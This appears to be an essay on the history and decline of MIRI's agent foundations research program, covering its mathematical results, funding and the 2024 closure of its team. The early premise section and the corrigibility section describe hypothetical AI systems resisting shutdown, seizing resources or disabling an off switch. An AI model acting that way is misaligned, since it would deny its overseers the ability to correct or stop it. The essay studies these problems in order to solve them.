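# Why agent foundations research shrank: the competing explanations

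## What agent foundations research tried to do

Agent foundations is a line of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research that seeks a mathematical theory of how agents, or systems that pursue goals, should reason, decide, and trust themselves and their successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded the program and focused mainly on it from 2013. MIRI wanted the theory to help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue goals that benefit people, and to be ready before anyone built a system smarter than its makers.

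MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set out the original plan in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute changed the document's title to this one in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda that it planned to pursue in parallel.

### Why theory had to come first

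The case for the program begins with the premise that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A system far more capable than people would therefore, by default, have reason to take resources that people are using and to resist being corrected or switched off.

Soares and Fallenstein doubted that testing would catch such behavior. They cited an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002, which used a genetic algorithm, a method that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. A smarter system could find more such unexpected solutions, some of them catastrophic.

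Confidence in a system would then have to rest on understanding why it works. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve, and an explanation of why that system solves it. The explanation has to wait until someone has a design to examine, but they thought work on stating the problem could begin right away.

MIRI wanted a description of general intelligence comparable to Claude Shannon's description of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is too large to build, but the concepts of trees and backtracking let a programmer explain why a practical shortcut should work.

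Soares and Fallenstein granted that ordinary AI research might produce this theory anyway, and that in many fields application has come before theory. But they worried that people could build a powerful system out of poorly understood parts and then be unable to align it. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, cites evolution as the precedent. Evolution produced human intelligence with no model of the process, and the resulting minds pursue aims that only loosely track genetic fitness.

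The 2014 plan also included only problems on which progress seemed possible, that few others were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to AI systems. The researchers expected the answers to help whether smarter-than-human AI came in ten years or in a hundred, and accepted the risk that work begun so early might prove irrelevant.

### The idealized agent and what it leaves out

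An idealized agent is a simplified mathematical model of a reasoner. The standard one maximizes expected utility. For each action *a* open to it, it takes every possible state of the world *s*, multiplies the probability of that state by the value of the result, and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a small example. A driver can go by the seaside or by the highway, and the numbers measure how much she likes each outcome.

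| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 20%, cloud at 30% and sun at 50%. The seaside road scores 0.2 + 1.5 + 3.5 = 5.2 and the highway scores 5, so she takes the seaside road.

The method works because the weather is the same whichever road she takes. Traffic is different because the driver is part of it, and thousands of other people are looking at the same navigation app and reasoning much as she does. If she concludes that she should take the seaside road, many of them will too, so the column she ends up in depends on the row she picks. Nor can she fill in the probabilities by working out what everybody will do, since she cannot model every driver in the city and she is one of the people she would have to predict. She also plans only the route. She leaves the steering and braking to herself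 an hour later, trusting decisions that she cannot foresee.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) named the general problem of how to describe an agent that is part of, and smaller than, the world it reasons about. They contrast such an agent with AIXI, a formal model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and it is outside the environments it considers, like a person playing a video game.

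Demski and Garrabrant objected to AIXI because an embedded agent has to solve different kinds of problems from the one AIXI solves, so even a good approximation to AIXI would not address them. They did not mind that AIXI cannot be run, and compared themselves to a computer scientist who studies an intractable model to understand something that also matters for tractable ones.

### Four groups of problems

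Demski and Garrabrant sorted these difficulties into four groups, while warning that they are entangled aspects of one problem.

Decision theory studies what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world. An agent that can predict its own behavior must work out what would happen if it did something it is not going to do. The world may also contain copies of the agent, or good predictors of it.

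The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can represent a world larger than itself. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of hypotheses and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. It usually assumes that the set contains the truth and that the reasoner sees every logical consequence of each hypothesis. Neither assumption suits a reasoner that is part of the world it models.

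Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can build, or grow into, something more intelligent that still pursues the original goals. The agent cannot check all of its successor's choices in advance, because if it could foresee them all, the successor would not be smarter. An agent that reasons by proof also faces a logical difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in trusting a successor that reasons the same way. Robust delegation includes corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction by the people who made it.

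Subsystem alignment means keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. An agent that wants to save the world might build a component that pursues only money, and that component's plans might wreck the world. Such a conflict can also arise by accident, when a search through a rich space of possible programs finds one that pursues a different objective.

### What the program produced

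The research produced mostly definitions, theorems and frameworks. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented the best-known result on world-models, a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, proved or not, and refines them over time. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results.

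Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). These are hypothetical devices that let programs reason about other programs with access to the same device, and they answer at random when a definite answer would create a paradox. They let game theory treat players as ordinary parts of the world. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) continues this work, covering players who know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies.

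Cartesian frames, the subject of the paper with the driver, are a calculus of the ways to divide a world into agent and environment. Under this calculus, a company and its sales department can both count as agents. Factored sets are a way to infer which events come earlier in time from patterns of statistical independence. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, developed them as an alternative to the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory associated with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, and the agent picks the action whose worst case is best. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) builds on her work by bounding how far an agent with such imprecise beliefs can fall short.

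### Deconfusion

Soares called the aim of this work deconfusion, by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI's researchers did not expect to install any of the work in a machine. Soares's example of deconfusion is infinity. A child asks how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians, especially Georg Cantor, worked out coherent concepts, and now an ordinary student can learn them and stop making the old mistakes. Soares thought that AI researchers in 2018 were as confused about words like "optimization" and "aiming" as mathematicians were about infinity before Cantor. On this view, much of the work was learning to state the alignment problem precisely.

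MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky put the idea into *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue set in a world with airplanes but no theory of orbits. An institute studies how to fire an ideal cannonball around a perfectly round, airless Earth so that it never lands. A skeptic objects that nobody is going to launch a spaceplane from a cannon. The researcher agrees, but replies that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The dialogue assumes that minds, like orbits, have a compact theory that can be found, and the reply is a good one if they do.

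The emphasis changed over the years. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein presented their problems as things it would be valuable to understand for aligning AI. Demski and Garrabrant described much the same list as a central mystery about how the world works, and said that their approach started from curiosity and confusion, whereas most alignment research starts from the requirements of a concrete system. They feared that developers would build powerful systems while still thinking in the wrong basic concepts, not that future machines would fail by being "bad at counterfactuals". The most recent statement, Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), takes a similar view. Gillen writes that theory should let researchers "ask different and more precise questions" about what a superintelligent system will do after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with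 other agents, and argues that engineers in most fields can already reason that way about situations they have never seen.

Progress toward deconfusion is hard to measure. No commercial AI system runs on logical induction, but its inventors never expected one to, so this isn't evidence that the work failed. There is also no agreed way to test whether the field is less confused than it used to be. Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, outsiders had to judge this mostly by abstract argument, with weak support from demonstrations. His best evidence was that conversations about AI risk went in circles in 1998 and had largely stopped doing so by 2018. That is a real change, but it came mainly from informal argument in books and essays. He claimed less for the mathematics, crediting logical induction with "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" when they talk about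 unproved theorems.

### Neither quite mathematics nor quite science

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, the agent foundations researcher Alex Altair (2025) argues that outsiders have trouble with the field partly because it fits no familiar category. Scientists look for a theory that explains something they have observed, then check its predictions. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and the theorems need not match anything in the world. Agent foundations researchers use almost entirely mathematical methods to study agents, which are things in the world, and they have not yet settled which mathematical objects are the right ones.

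Altair therefore plans no experiments. The powerful agents in question do not exist, building one to study it would be far too dangerous, and in Altair's view current AI models do not display the phenomenon. The field already has enough data, since researchers know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, but it lacks an understanding of what follows from them. Altair's precedent is the theory of computation, much of which Alan Turing and others worked out by thought before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

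A self-described outsider to AI safety replied to the post by asking why anyone should trust a theory of agents about the first dangerous AI system if it explains nothing about humans, who are generally intelligent and partly agent-like, or about today's AI models, which are easy to test. The commenter added that computation may be an unusually lucky case, since many intuitive notions have never been neatly formalized, and that people remember the abstract mathematics that later proved useful but forget the far larger amount that did not. Another reader answered that most experiments don't produce anything useful either, and that relativity and information theory also grew out of thinking about first principles. The commenter replied that such ideas earned acceptance only after experiments had corrected or confirmed them.

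The commenter has the stronger argument about whether the field can use current systems as test cases. Altair says that today's models do not show the relevant phenomenon, but that is difficult to establish without a settled definition of an agent. Some work in the tradition now includes limited experiments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a simulated choice between two slot machines, where an unknown and possibly hostile process resets the odds at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent kept to the machine with the better guarantee, even when the other one kept paying more, and its worst possible result was better than a conventional learner's. The simulation confirms that the mathematics behaves as intended in a world its designers specified, but the commenter was asking for a comparison between the theory and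 agents that nobody designed to fit it.

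## What shrank, when, and by how much

People who say that agent foundations research shrank may mean any of three things. MIRI reduced its own work on it and eventually stopped. The total number of people working on it may have fallen. It also now makes up a smaller share of alignment research, which has grown a great deal since 2013.

Agent foundations can shrink as a share of the field even if no researchers leave. Suppose 20 people work on it in a field of 50. If the field grows to 1,000 and the same 20 carry on, their share falls from 40% to 2%. An organization can also close its team without reducing the number of researchers, if they find support elsewhere. Whatever made MIRI's leaders lose hope in the work might therefore explain why MIRI stopped, but have little to do with what newcomers to the field chose to study.

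### From main focus to closure

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told much of the institute's history in its 2024 strategy update. The timeline below combines his account with later announcements.

- In 2013 MIRI made agent foundations its main focus. It also tried to help the young alignment field outside the institute get off to a good start.
- In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a separate, engineering-heavy research push. Some of its researchers carried on with agent foundations.
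- In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed". MIRI (2024), in a year-end update for donors, dated the scaling back of its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021.
- In 2021 and 2022 MIRI's leaders looked for a more promising plan. Meanwhile they gave both research programs what Bourgon calls "smaller-scale support".
- In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, having come to doubt that alignment research could succeed in time.
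- In June 2024 MIRI closed its agent foundations team.
- In 2026 several former members of that team formed a new one at Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit.

Agent foundations stopped being MIRI's main work in 2017 and stopped being part of MIRI in 2024. In the seven years between, it was a minority program at an institute whose leaders were mostly interested in something else. The two changes need not have the same cause. Bourgon lists the release of OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among the events that made some people at MIRI more pessimistic in 2023, but those models cannot explain a decision MIRI made in 2017.

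### Whether MIRI gave up

Well before MIRI closed the team, outsiders began saying that it had given up. Many pointed to Yudkowsky's April Fools' Day essay from 2022, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". A MIRI employee answered them in a comment that Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed. The employee wrote that much of MIRI's research leadership did think humanity's chances were very low and would make decisions accordingly, but that this was not wildly different from their view for much of MIRI's past. Yudkowsky had used "dignity" to mean working to make a catastrophe less likely.

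The argument came up again in a 2023 online discussion. One participant thought people could reasonably have concluded long before the essay that MIRI was giving up, because 2017 to 2021 looked sparse compared with 2013 to 2016, when the institute held workshops and published much more. Another thought MIRI had "at least temporarily" given up on carrying out technical research agendas itself.

MIRI's staff rejected both versions. One wrote that MIRI had written up more of its research between 2013 and 2016, but had not necessarily done more. The same person wrote that MIRI never stopped working on agent foundations after 2017 and "just did other things too". Duncan Sabien, who worked in operations at MIRI, wrote that the agent foundations research had "stuttered a bit" as the team went remote and its membership changed, but had been "continuous throughout". MIRI was still paying for Garrabrant's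 research, including retreats and workshops with the Topos Institute, a mathematics research organization.

Sabien suggested that the critics had noticed a change in Soares and Yudkowsky. Both would have said in 2020 that they regularly spent hours each day on technical research, but would have said in 2023 that they did not. A colleague agreed, and added that the two saw no technical agenda promising enough to work on themselves or to make the institute's overriding priority. Other MIRI researchers were more hopeful about some of the work. The colleague objected to "given up" because it suggested that MIRI knew what to do but did not want to do it, when MIRI did not know what to do.

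The staff were right about the years from 2017 to 2023. MIRI paid for an agent foundations team, which produced work such as Cartesian frames and factored sets. But Bourgon reports that the team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and that MIRI made no effort to expand it. By 2023 its two most influential backers had also stopped doing technical research of any kind. According to Bourgon, both had come to think that people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting technical alignment. The team then depended on leaders who expected little from it. The critics were wrong about what MIRI had already done, but they had noticed that the program was heading toward decline.

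### The closure in June 2024

MIRI announced in its newsletter of June 14, 2024 that it was closing its agent foundations team (MIRI 2024). The team's members, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. Since then, AI capabilities had advanced rapidly, and the two had grown increasingly pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" and had turned to other priorities.

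Senior leaders had considered alternatives, including changing what the team worked on and making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives donations and handles administration for a group without charitable status. The group would have relied on funding given specifically for its work, as did AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI already hosted. The leaders decided that parting ways "made the most sense". They thanked the team for "stellar work" but did not explain why they rejected the alternatives.

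A reader of the newsletter on the forum LessWrong was surprised that MIRI had rejected fiscal sponsorship. MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to AI development, and the reader asked why it wouldn't at least host research on problems that somebody would have to use the extra time to solve. MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. Bensinger personally thought it better that the work existed.

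The newsletter cited a shortage of time, which counts against all slow research, while Bensinger described a judgment about agent foundations compared with other alignment work that MIRI was still willing to fund. Both explanations can be true if MIRI's leaders thought agent foundations was slower than the alternatives. They may also have thought it was less likely to succeed, regardless of time. Another reader asked for a postmortem on the program, which might have settled this, but nobody from MIRI offered one in the discussion.

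In a note attached to Bourgon's strategy update, MIRI's Lisa Thiergart argued that the organization should keep a substantial focus on research because research was its greater advantage in the medium to long term. Thiergart mainly wanted technical work to support regulation, but suggested that MIRI could use its experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for it.

Abram Demski, one of the researchers who lost their jobs, published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) on August 8. The newsletter had described the team as "parting ways" with MIRI, but Demski wrote that the institute had "eliminated" the team as part of a change of strategy. By then Demski had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. Demski had spent much of the research time in the first half of the year engaging with the decision process, and later applying for grants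 and looking for a job. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to keep doing much the same research, and Demski planned to do so, with some help from small monthly donations through Patreon.

By this account, the team's research had slowed well before its last day. The public had little warning of the closure. Two months before the announcement, MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it was "continuing to support various technical research programs" while making communication and policy its top priority. That was accurate but gave no sign that one of those programs was about to end.

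One supporter of the research drafted an open letter against the closure but decided not to publish it. After talking with the team, the supporter concluded that raising their own money and choosing their own agendas would be healthier for the researchers than staying in an organization that was "not hopeful about their work". The supporter was helping them look for a fiscal sponsor and expected this to work for most of them as individuals. However, the supporter reported that they had not yet agreed on a leadership structure or a common agenda.

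### Staff, papers and money at MIRI

No one has published a yearly count of MIRI's agent foundations team. Bourgon said the team kept its size in 2021 and 2022 but gave no number. Even a full staff list would leave some cases unclear. For example, MIRI paid for several years of Vanessa Kosoy's research, which a MIRI employee traced to the 2017 program rather than the original agenda. But her work is a mathematical theory of agents, and most people would now call it agent foundations.

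No one has published a count of the program's papers by year, and such a count would be a poor measure of research effort. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping results private unless it had a reason to publish them, so a later drop in papers could reflect the policy, a drop in research, or both.

MIRI's published figures for total spending offer some indirect evidence. Spending fell about 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, the highest and lowest years between 2019 and 2023. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, so most of the savings probably came from elsewhere, most likely the failed 2017 push. In late 2024, MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year and end it with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It planned to spend more in 2025 as it hired people for communications and governance. MIRI therefore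 closed the team while it had reserves and was growing in other areas.

Agent foundations research at MIRI went from the institute's main focus in 2013 to nothing in mid-2024. How it shrank in between is uncertain, but the decline does not look steady. The program lost its priority in 2017, its team stayed the same size for at least part of the following period, and then the program ended within a few months.

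### Researchers outside MIRI

The best figures for people doing such work elsewhere come from an annual series of surveys. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) sorts the field into research agendas and estimates the number of full-time equivalents working on each, so two people working half-time count as one. Its compilers called it shallow because they spent only about an hour on each entry, used only public information, and were not specialists in most of the subjects.

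The review lists "MIRI Agent Foundations" in a section called the graveyard, for agendas known to be inactive, and notes that some of the people were continuing to work on alignment elsewhere. It also lists several active projects with similar aims. The compilers estimated that three people were working on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism. They estimated two for Alex Altair's project to define terms such as "agency" and "structure" mathematically, a figure Altair supplied as the average for the year, and half a person for formal work on the boundary between an agent and its environment.

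For five other agendas, they gave only a range of one to ten people each. These agendas are natural abstractions (whether different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts), the formal study of corrigibility, how smaller agents combine into larger ones, what optimization is, and how to give an AI a fully formal goal. All eight entries add up to between 10 and 55 full-time researchers. This range is only a rough guide, because some people appear under more than one heading and another reader might define agent foundations differently.

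The projects also had little funding. The compilers found $123,000 in publicly announced funding for the learning-theoretic agenda over 2023 and 2024, $60,000 for Altair's project and $55,000 for the work on formal goals, a total of $238,000. They found $9.8 million for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does many kinds of safety work. Counting private grants and salaries would change these figures, and the compilers found no public figure for several of the theoretical agendas.

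The following year's survey, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers some of the same lines of work, so those can be compared across the two years. "Iterative alignment" is the compilers' name for training current models toward better outputs, which other researchers call prosaic alignment.

| Line of work | Full-time equivalents, 2024 | Full-time equivalents, 2025 |
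|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Formal theory of corrigibility | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Capability evaluations | 100+ | 100+ |
| Iterative alignment | 1,000+ | over 500 |

The size ranges for the theoretical agendas did not change, but an agenda could grow from two people to nine and stay in the same range. The figure for iterative alignment fell by about half, though AI companies surely did not lay off half the people who train their models. The 2025 compilers described their figure as an estimate "in some sense", and the drop more likely reflects a different guess or a different idea of whom to include. Other differences between the years should therefore be treated with caution.

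The publication lists in the 2025 survey are better evidence that the researchers kept working. Under natural abstractions, Arb Research listed a piece by Demski on "condensation", a theory of concepts, and a paper by Garrabrant and others on factored space models, which concern cause and effect at different levels of description. Both had lost their jobs at MIRI the year before. Jeremy Gillen, who later announced the new team at Resolution, is listed under corrigibility.

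No one has published a count of the former MIRI researchers who kept working on agent foundations full-time, or of the people doing such work anywhere before the surveys began in 2023. The field lost some research time to the closure, since Demski spent months on the decision process, grant applications and job hunting. But the evidence does not show that fewer people were working on agent foundations in 2025 than in 2016. There may even have been more, spread across small projects with little money.

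### The share of the field

The fall in share is the largest of the three changes and depends least on exact numbers. The 2024 survey reports more than 100 people working on evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they tend to behave, more than 100 on interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model, and more than 1,000 on iterative alignment. Counted together with those 1,200 people, 10 to 55 theorists make up about 1% to 4% of the total.

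The theorists' share depends heavily on whether the total includes iterative alignment, much of which is ordinary work to make a commercial product behave well. The survey's compilers called it a "non-agenda". Without it, the same theorists make up between 5% and 22% of the total. That range is too high because the total leaves out dozens of smaller agendas in the survey, from red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) to cooperation between AI systems. Agent foundations can therefore look negligible or healthy, depending on whether the total counts everyone who trains a chatbot or only researchers with a theory of how their work prevents a catastrophe.

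Still, by any reasonable count, agent foundations' share of the alignment field has fallen steeply since 2013. MIRI then believed that the field outside MIRI had yet to start, and it made agent foundations the main focus of its own work. A decade later, hundreds of people worked on evaluations and interpretability alone. To keep even a third of a field that size, agent foundations would have needed at least 100 researchers, about twice the highest estimate for 2024. Its share would have fallen steeply even if MIRI had kept its team and every theorist had stayed.

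## The explanation that the problems were too hard

One explanation for why agent foundations research shrank is that the problems were too hard. Researchers got few results, so they and their backers lost hope, and the program then lost its staff and funding.

The problems were as hard in 2013 as in 2024, so difficulty alone cannot explain why support fell when it did. People must have learned that the work was harder than they had thought, or that they had less time for it. The dates only loosely fit the idea that failures were mounting, since MIRI moved its main effort to other work in 2017, a year after Garrabrant and colleagues presented logical induction, the program's best-known result.

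"Too hard" can also mean three things. There may be no simple theory of minds to find, in which case theorists would go on proving elegant results that never connect with real systems. A theory may exist but be beyond people of present intelligence, in which case they would keep stalling at the same obstacles. Or people may be able to find it, but only over decades, in which case they would solve old problems one at a time, at long intervals.

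### The Löbian obstacle

An AI system might be designed to act only when it has proved that an action is safe. To build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms, it would have to prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It cannot check those actions one by one, so it has to argue generally that the successor will act only on what it has proved, that whatever it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe. The problem is the assumption that whatever the successor proves is true.

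In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about claims of this kind. Write □P for "P is provable". As Demski and Garrabrant state it, the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement P could prove it for "0 = 1", and so could prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable, although that seems a modest thing for a reasoner to believe about itself.

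This leaves the builder unable to approve a successor as logically strong as itself. It can approve one with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor can approve only a still weaker one, and after enough generations the successors can prove too little to be useful. The same difficulty arises when a system decides whether to trust its future self. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013. Proof was the clearest standard of justified trust that anyone had, although nobody expected real AI systems to act only on proofs. Requiring it ruled out the self-improvement that the researchers wanted to model.

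MIRI's researchers made progress by giving up certainty. Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within an arbitrarily small error. Logical induction went much further. It works like a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true and the price is the probability. The traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. For example, about a tenth of the digits of π seem to be sevens. If the prices didn't reflect this, a simple program could profit from the mistake again and again, so the algorithm has to correct them.

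A reasoner of this kind can also trust its future self. In the long run, if it learns that its later self will give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it will already give the statement a probability of at least about 90%. This is possible even though Löb's theorem prevents a reasoner from proving that all its later proofs are correct.

Logical induction left large gaps. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long the prices may stay bad, and the algorithm needs far more computing power than any real machine has. It also doesn't specify how a reasoner should act on its beliefs.

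### The 5 and 10 problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that cares only about money and is choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. They use this choice to show how an agent that understands itself perfectly can take the $5 without making a logical error.

The agent knows its own program and the program of its small world, which pays out whatever the agent picks. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

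In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true of any agent that does not take the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent searches long enough to find it.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. P is then true. The first half holds because the world pays $5, and the second half holds because the agent does not take the $10.
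4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can follow this reasoning too, and proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer does not help, because a longer search makes the agent more likely to find the proof. Experience does not correct the mistake either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have received.

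They admit that they rigged the example a little by making the $10 the default and the $5 the response to a proof. A fairer agent would search for proofs about the results of its actions, starting with the shortest, and then take the better action. Here it finds an honest proof first and takes the $10. But if someone rewrites the world's program so that it pays the same amounts but is harder to predict, the honest proofs get longer while the spurious ones barely do, so the agent finds a spurious proof first.

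Switching from proof to probability raises a similar problem. The usual way to estimate the result B of an action A is to divide the probability of both by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it will not do A, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. A little uncertainty gives the formula a value, but not necessarily a sensible one. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because only a damaged version of itself would do it, so it keeps going left even if the right path is better.

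Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns their effects. But it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose it is applying to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. The interviewer may overlook a rare random theft, so the agent's experiments suggest that it benefits from stealing. But if it made stealing its regular policy, the interviewer would see that and reject the agent.

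People don't have this problem. A person who asks what would happen if they took the $5 may think "I'd have to be blind", and still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people make this choice in a way that nobody yet understands. They consider the example important because the theory fails even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum.

Researchers did better on a related problem, where other people can predict what the agent will do. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, whose payoff rewards honesty, then states the probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. When Alice draws a low card, she is tempted to show it, because *p* is then 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that any hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on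 every high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents.

Updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives the better answer. An agent using it follows the policy that its earlier self would have committed to, so Alice keeps even her low cards hidden. But the earlier self must have foreseen every situation that could arise. An agent smaller than its world will run into possibilities it had never considered, and the theory has no rule for those cases.

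### What researchers solved between 2013 and 2026

Research on other problems also made real advances that stopped short of a usable theory. One problem concerns learners whose hypotheses are all false. If each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, a Bayesian learner's total score can never fall more than log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, behind that of a hypothesis with a starting weight of 1/1,000. This holds even if every hypothesis is false. But Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that the guarantee covers only predictions. When the true hypothesis is missing, the learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and the known proofs that AIXI acts well all assume that it is included. Kosoy designed infra-Bayesianism to address this gap, and the regret bounds of 2025 extended its guarantees about actions.

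The theory of agents that reason about each other also moved forward, but ten years passed between reflective oracles and their extension to unknown games.

Corrigibility has been much harder to solve. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to write down a goal for an AI system with an off switch. Suppose the system expects 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone switches it off. It will sacrifice up to 10 points to disable the switch. If its designers offer 11 points for being switched off, it will try to get someone to press the switch. The researchers therefore looked at giving it exactly enough points for being switched off to make it indifferent. An indifferent system has no reason to block the switch or to maintain it. If maintaining the wiring takes any resources, the system will let it decay, and it may build successors that have no switch.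 The researchers concluded that none of their proposals did everything they wanted. Corrigibility was still on Demski and Garrabrant's list of open problems in 2019, and Arb Research listed it as an active subject in 2025.

Two recent lines of work come from people who used to be at MIRI. One is condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which Demski explained in a 2025 essay. Eisenstat studies how to divide information into pieces, like well-labeled notebooks, so that answering a question requires only a few of them. Ordinary data compression packs information as tightly as possible, but a reader may have to unpack all of it to answer one question. In Eisenstat's theory, the pieces serve as concepts. Under certain conditions, two efficient ways of dividing the same information must use pieces that roughly correspond. If that held for real AI systems, people might be able to find their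 own concepts inside them.

Demski's Understanding Trust project returns to the 2013 question behind the Löbian obstacle, which is when an agent that can rewrite itself would choose to keep its current way of reasoning and deciding. The project is more a research program than a finished result, and it shows that the question is still open in its general form.

Some basic work also remains undone. In the 2023 discussion of whether MIRI had given up, one participant pointed out that nobody had written a program of limited size that implements something like updateless decision theory. The participant also knew of no one who could use such theories to calculate the right play in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses.

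Progress continued, but it was slow and uneven. Researchers learned a good deal about how an agent could form beliefs about mathematics, itself and other agents, but much less about how it should choose or how to make it accept correction. Questions about choice and correction matter more to anyone who wants a safe machine soon, so a donor could reasonably have been disappointed even though the program was producing good theorems. Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, was unimpressed by MIRI's papers as early as 2016.

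The advances fit the view that the work is possible but slow. They do not rule out the more pessimistic views, because the remaining problems could differ in kind from those on which researchers have made progress.

### Whether minds have a simple theory

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued in September 2018 that many people around MIRI took for granted what he called "realism about rationality". A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, which physicists can define with a short equation and prove things about. Ngo thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness, which biologists can't define that way because how fit an animal is depends on nearly everything about its body and surroundings. His reason was that human brains and artificial neural networks are both messy, and he traced much of his skepticism about agent foundations to this disagreement.

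Several people in the field replied that they did not hold the view he described. One wrote that there was probably no true rationality or true decision theory "out there in the world", and that they worked on agent foundations because they were still confused about what those words referred to. Demski accepted the comparison with fitness but drew the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that although fitness may be too complicated to calculate, biologists have a theory of evolution and have built further theories on it, such as the one that explains why animals help their relatives.

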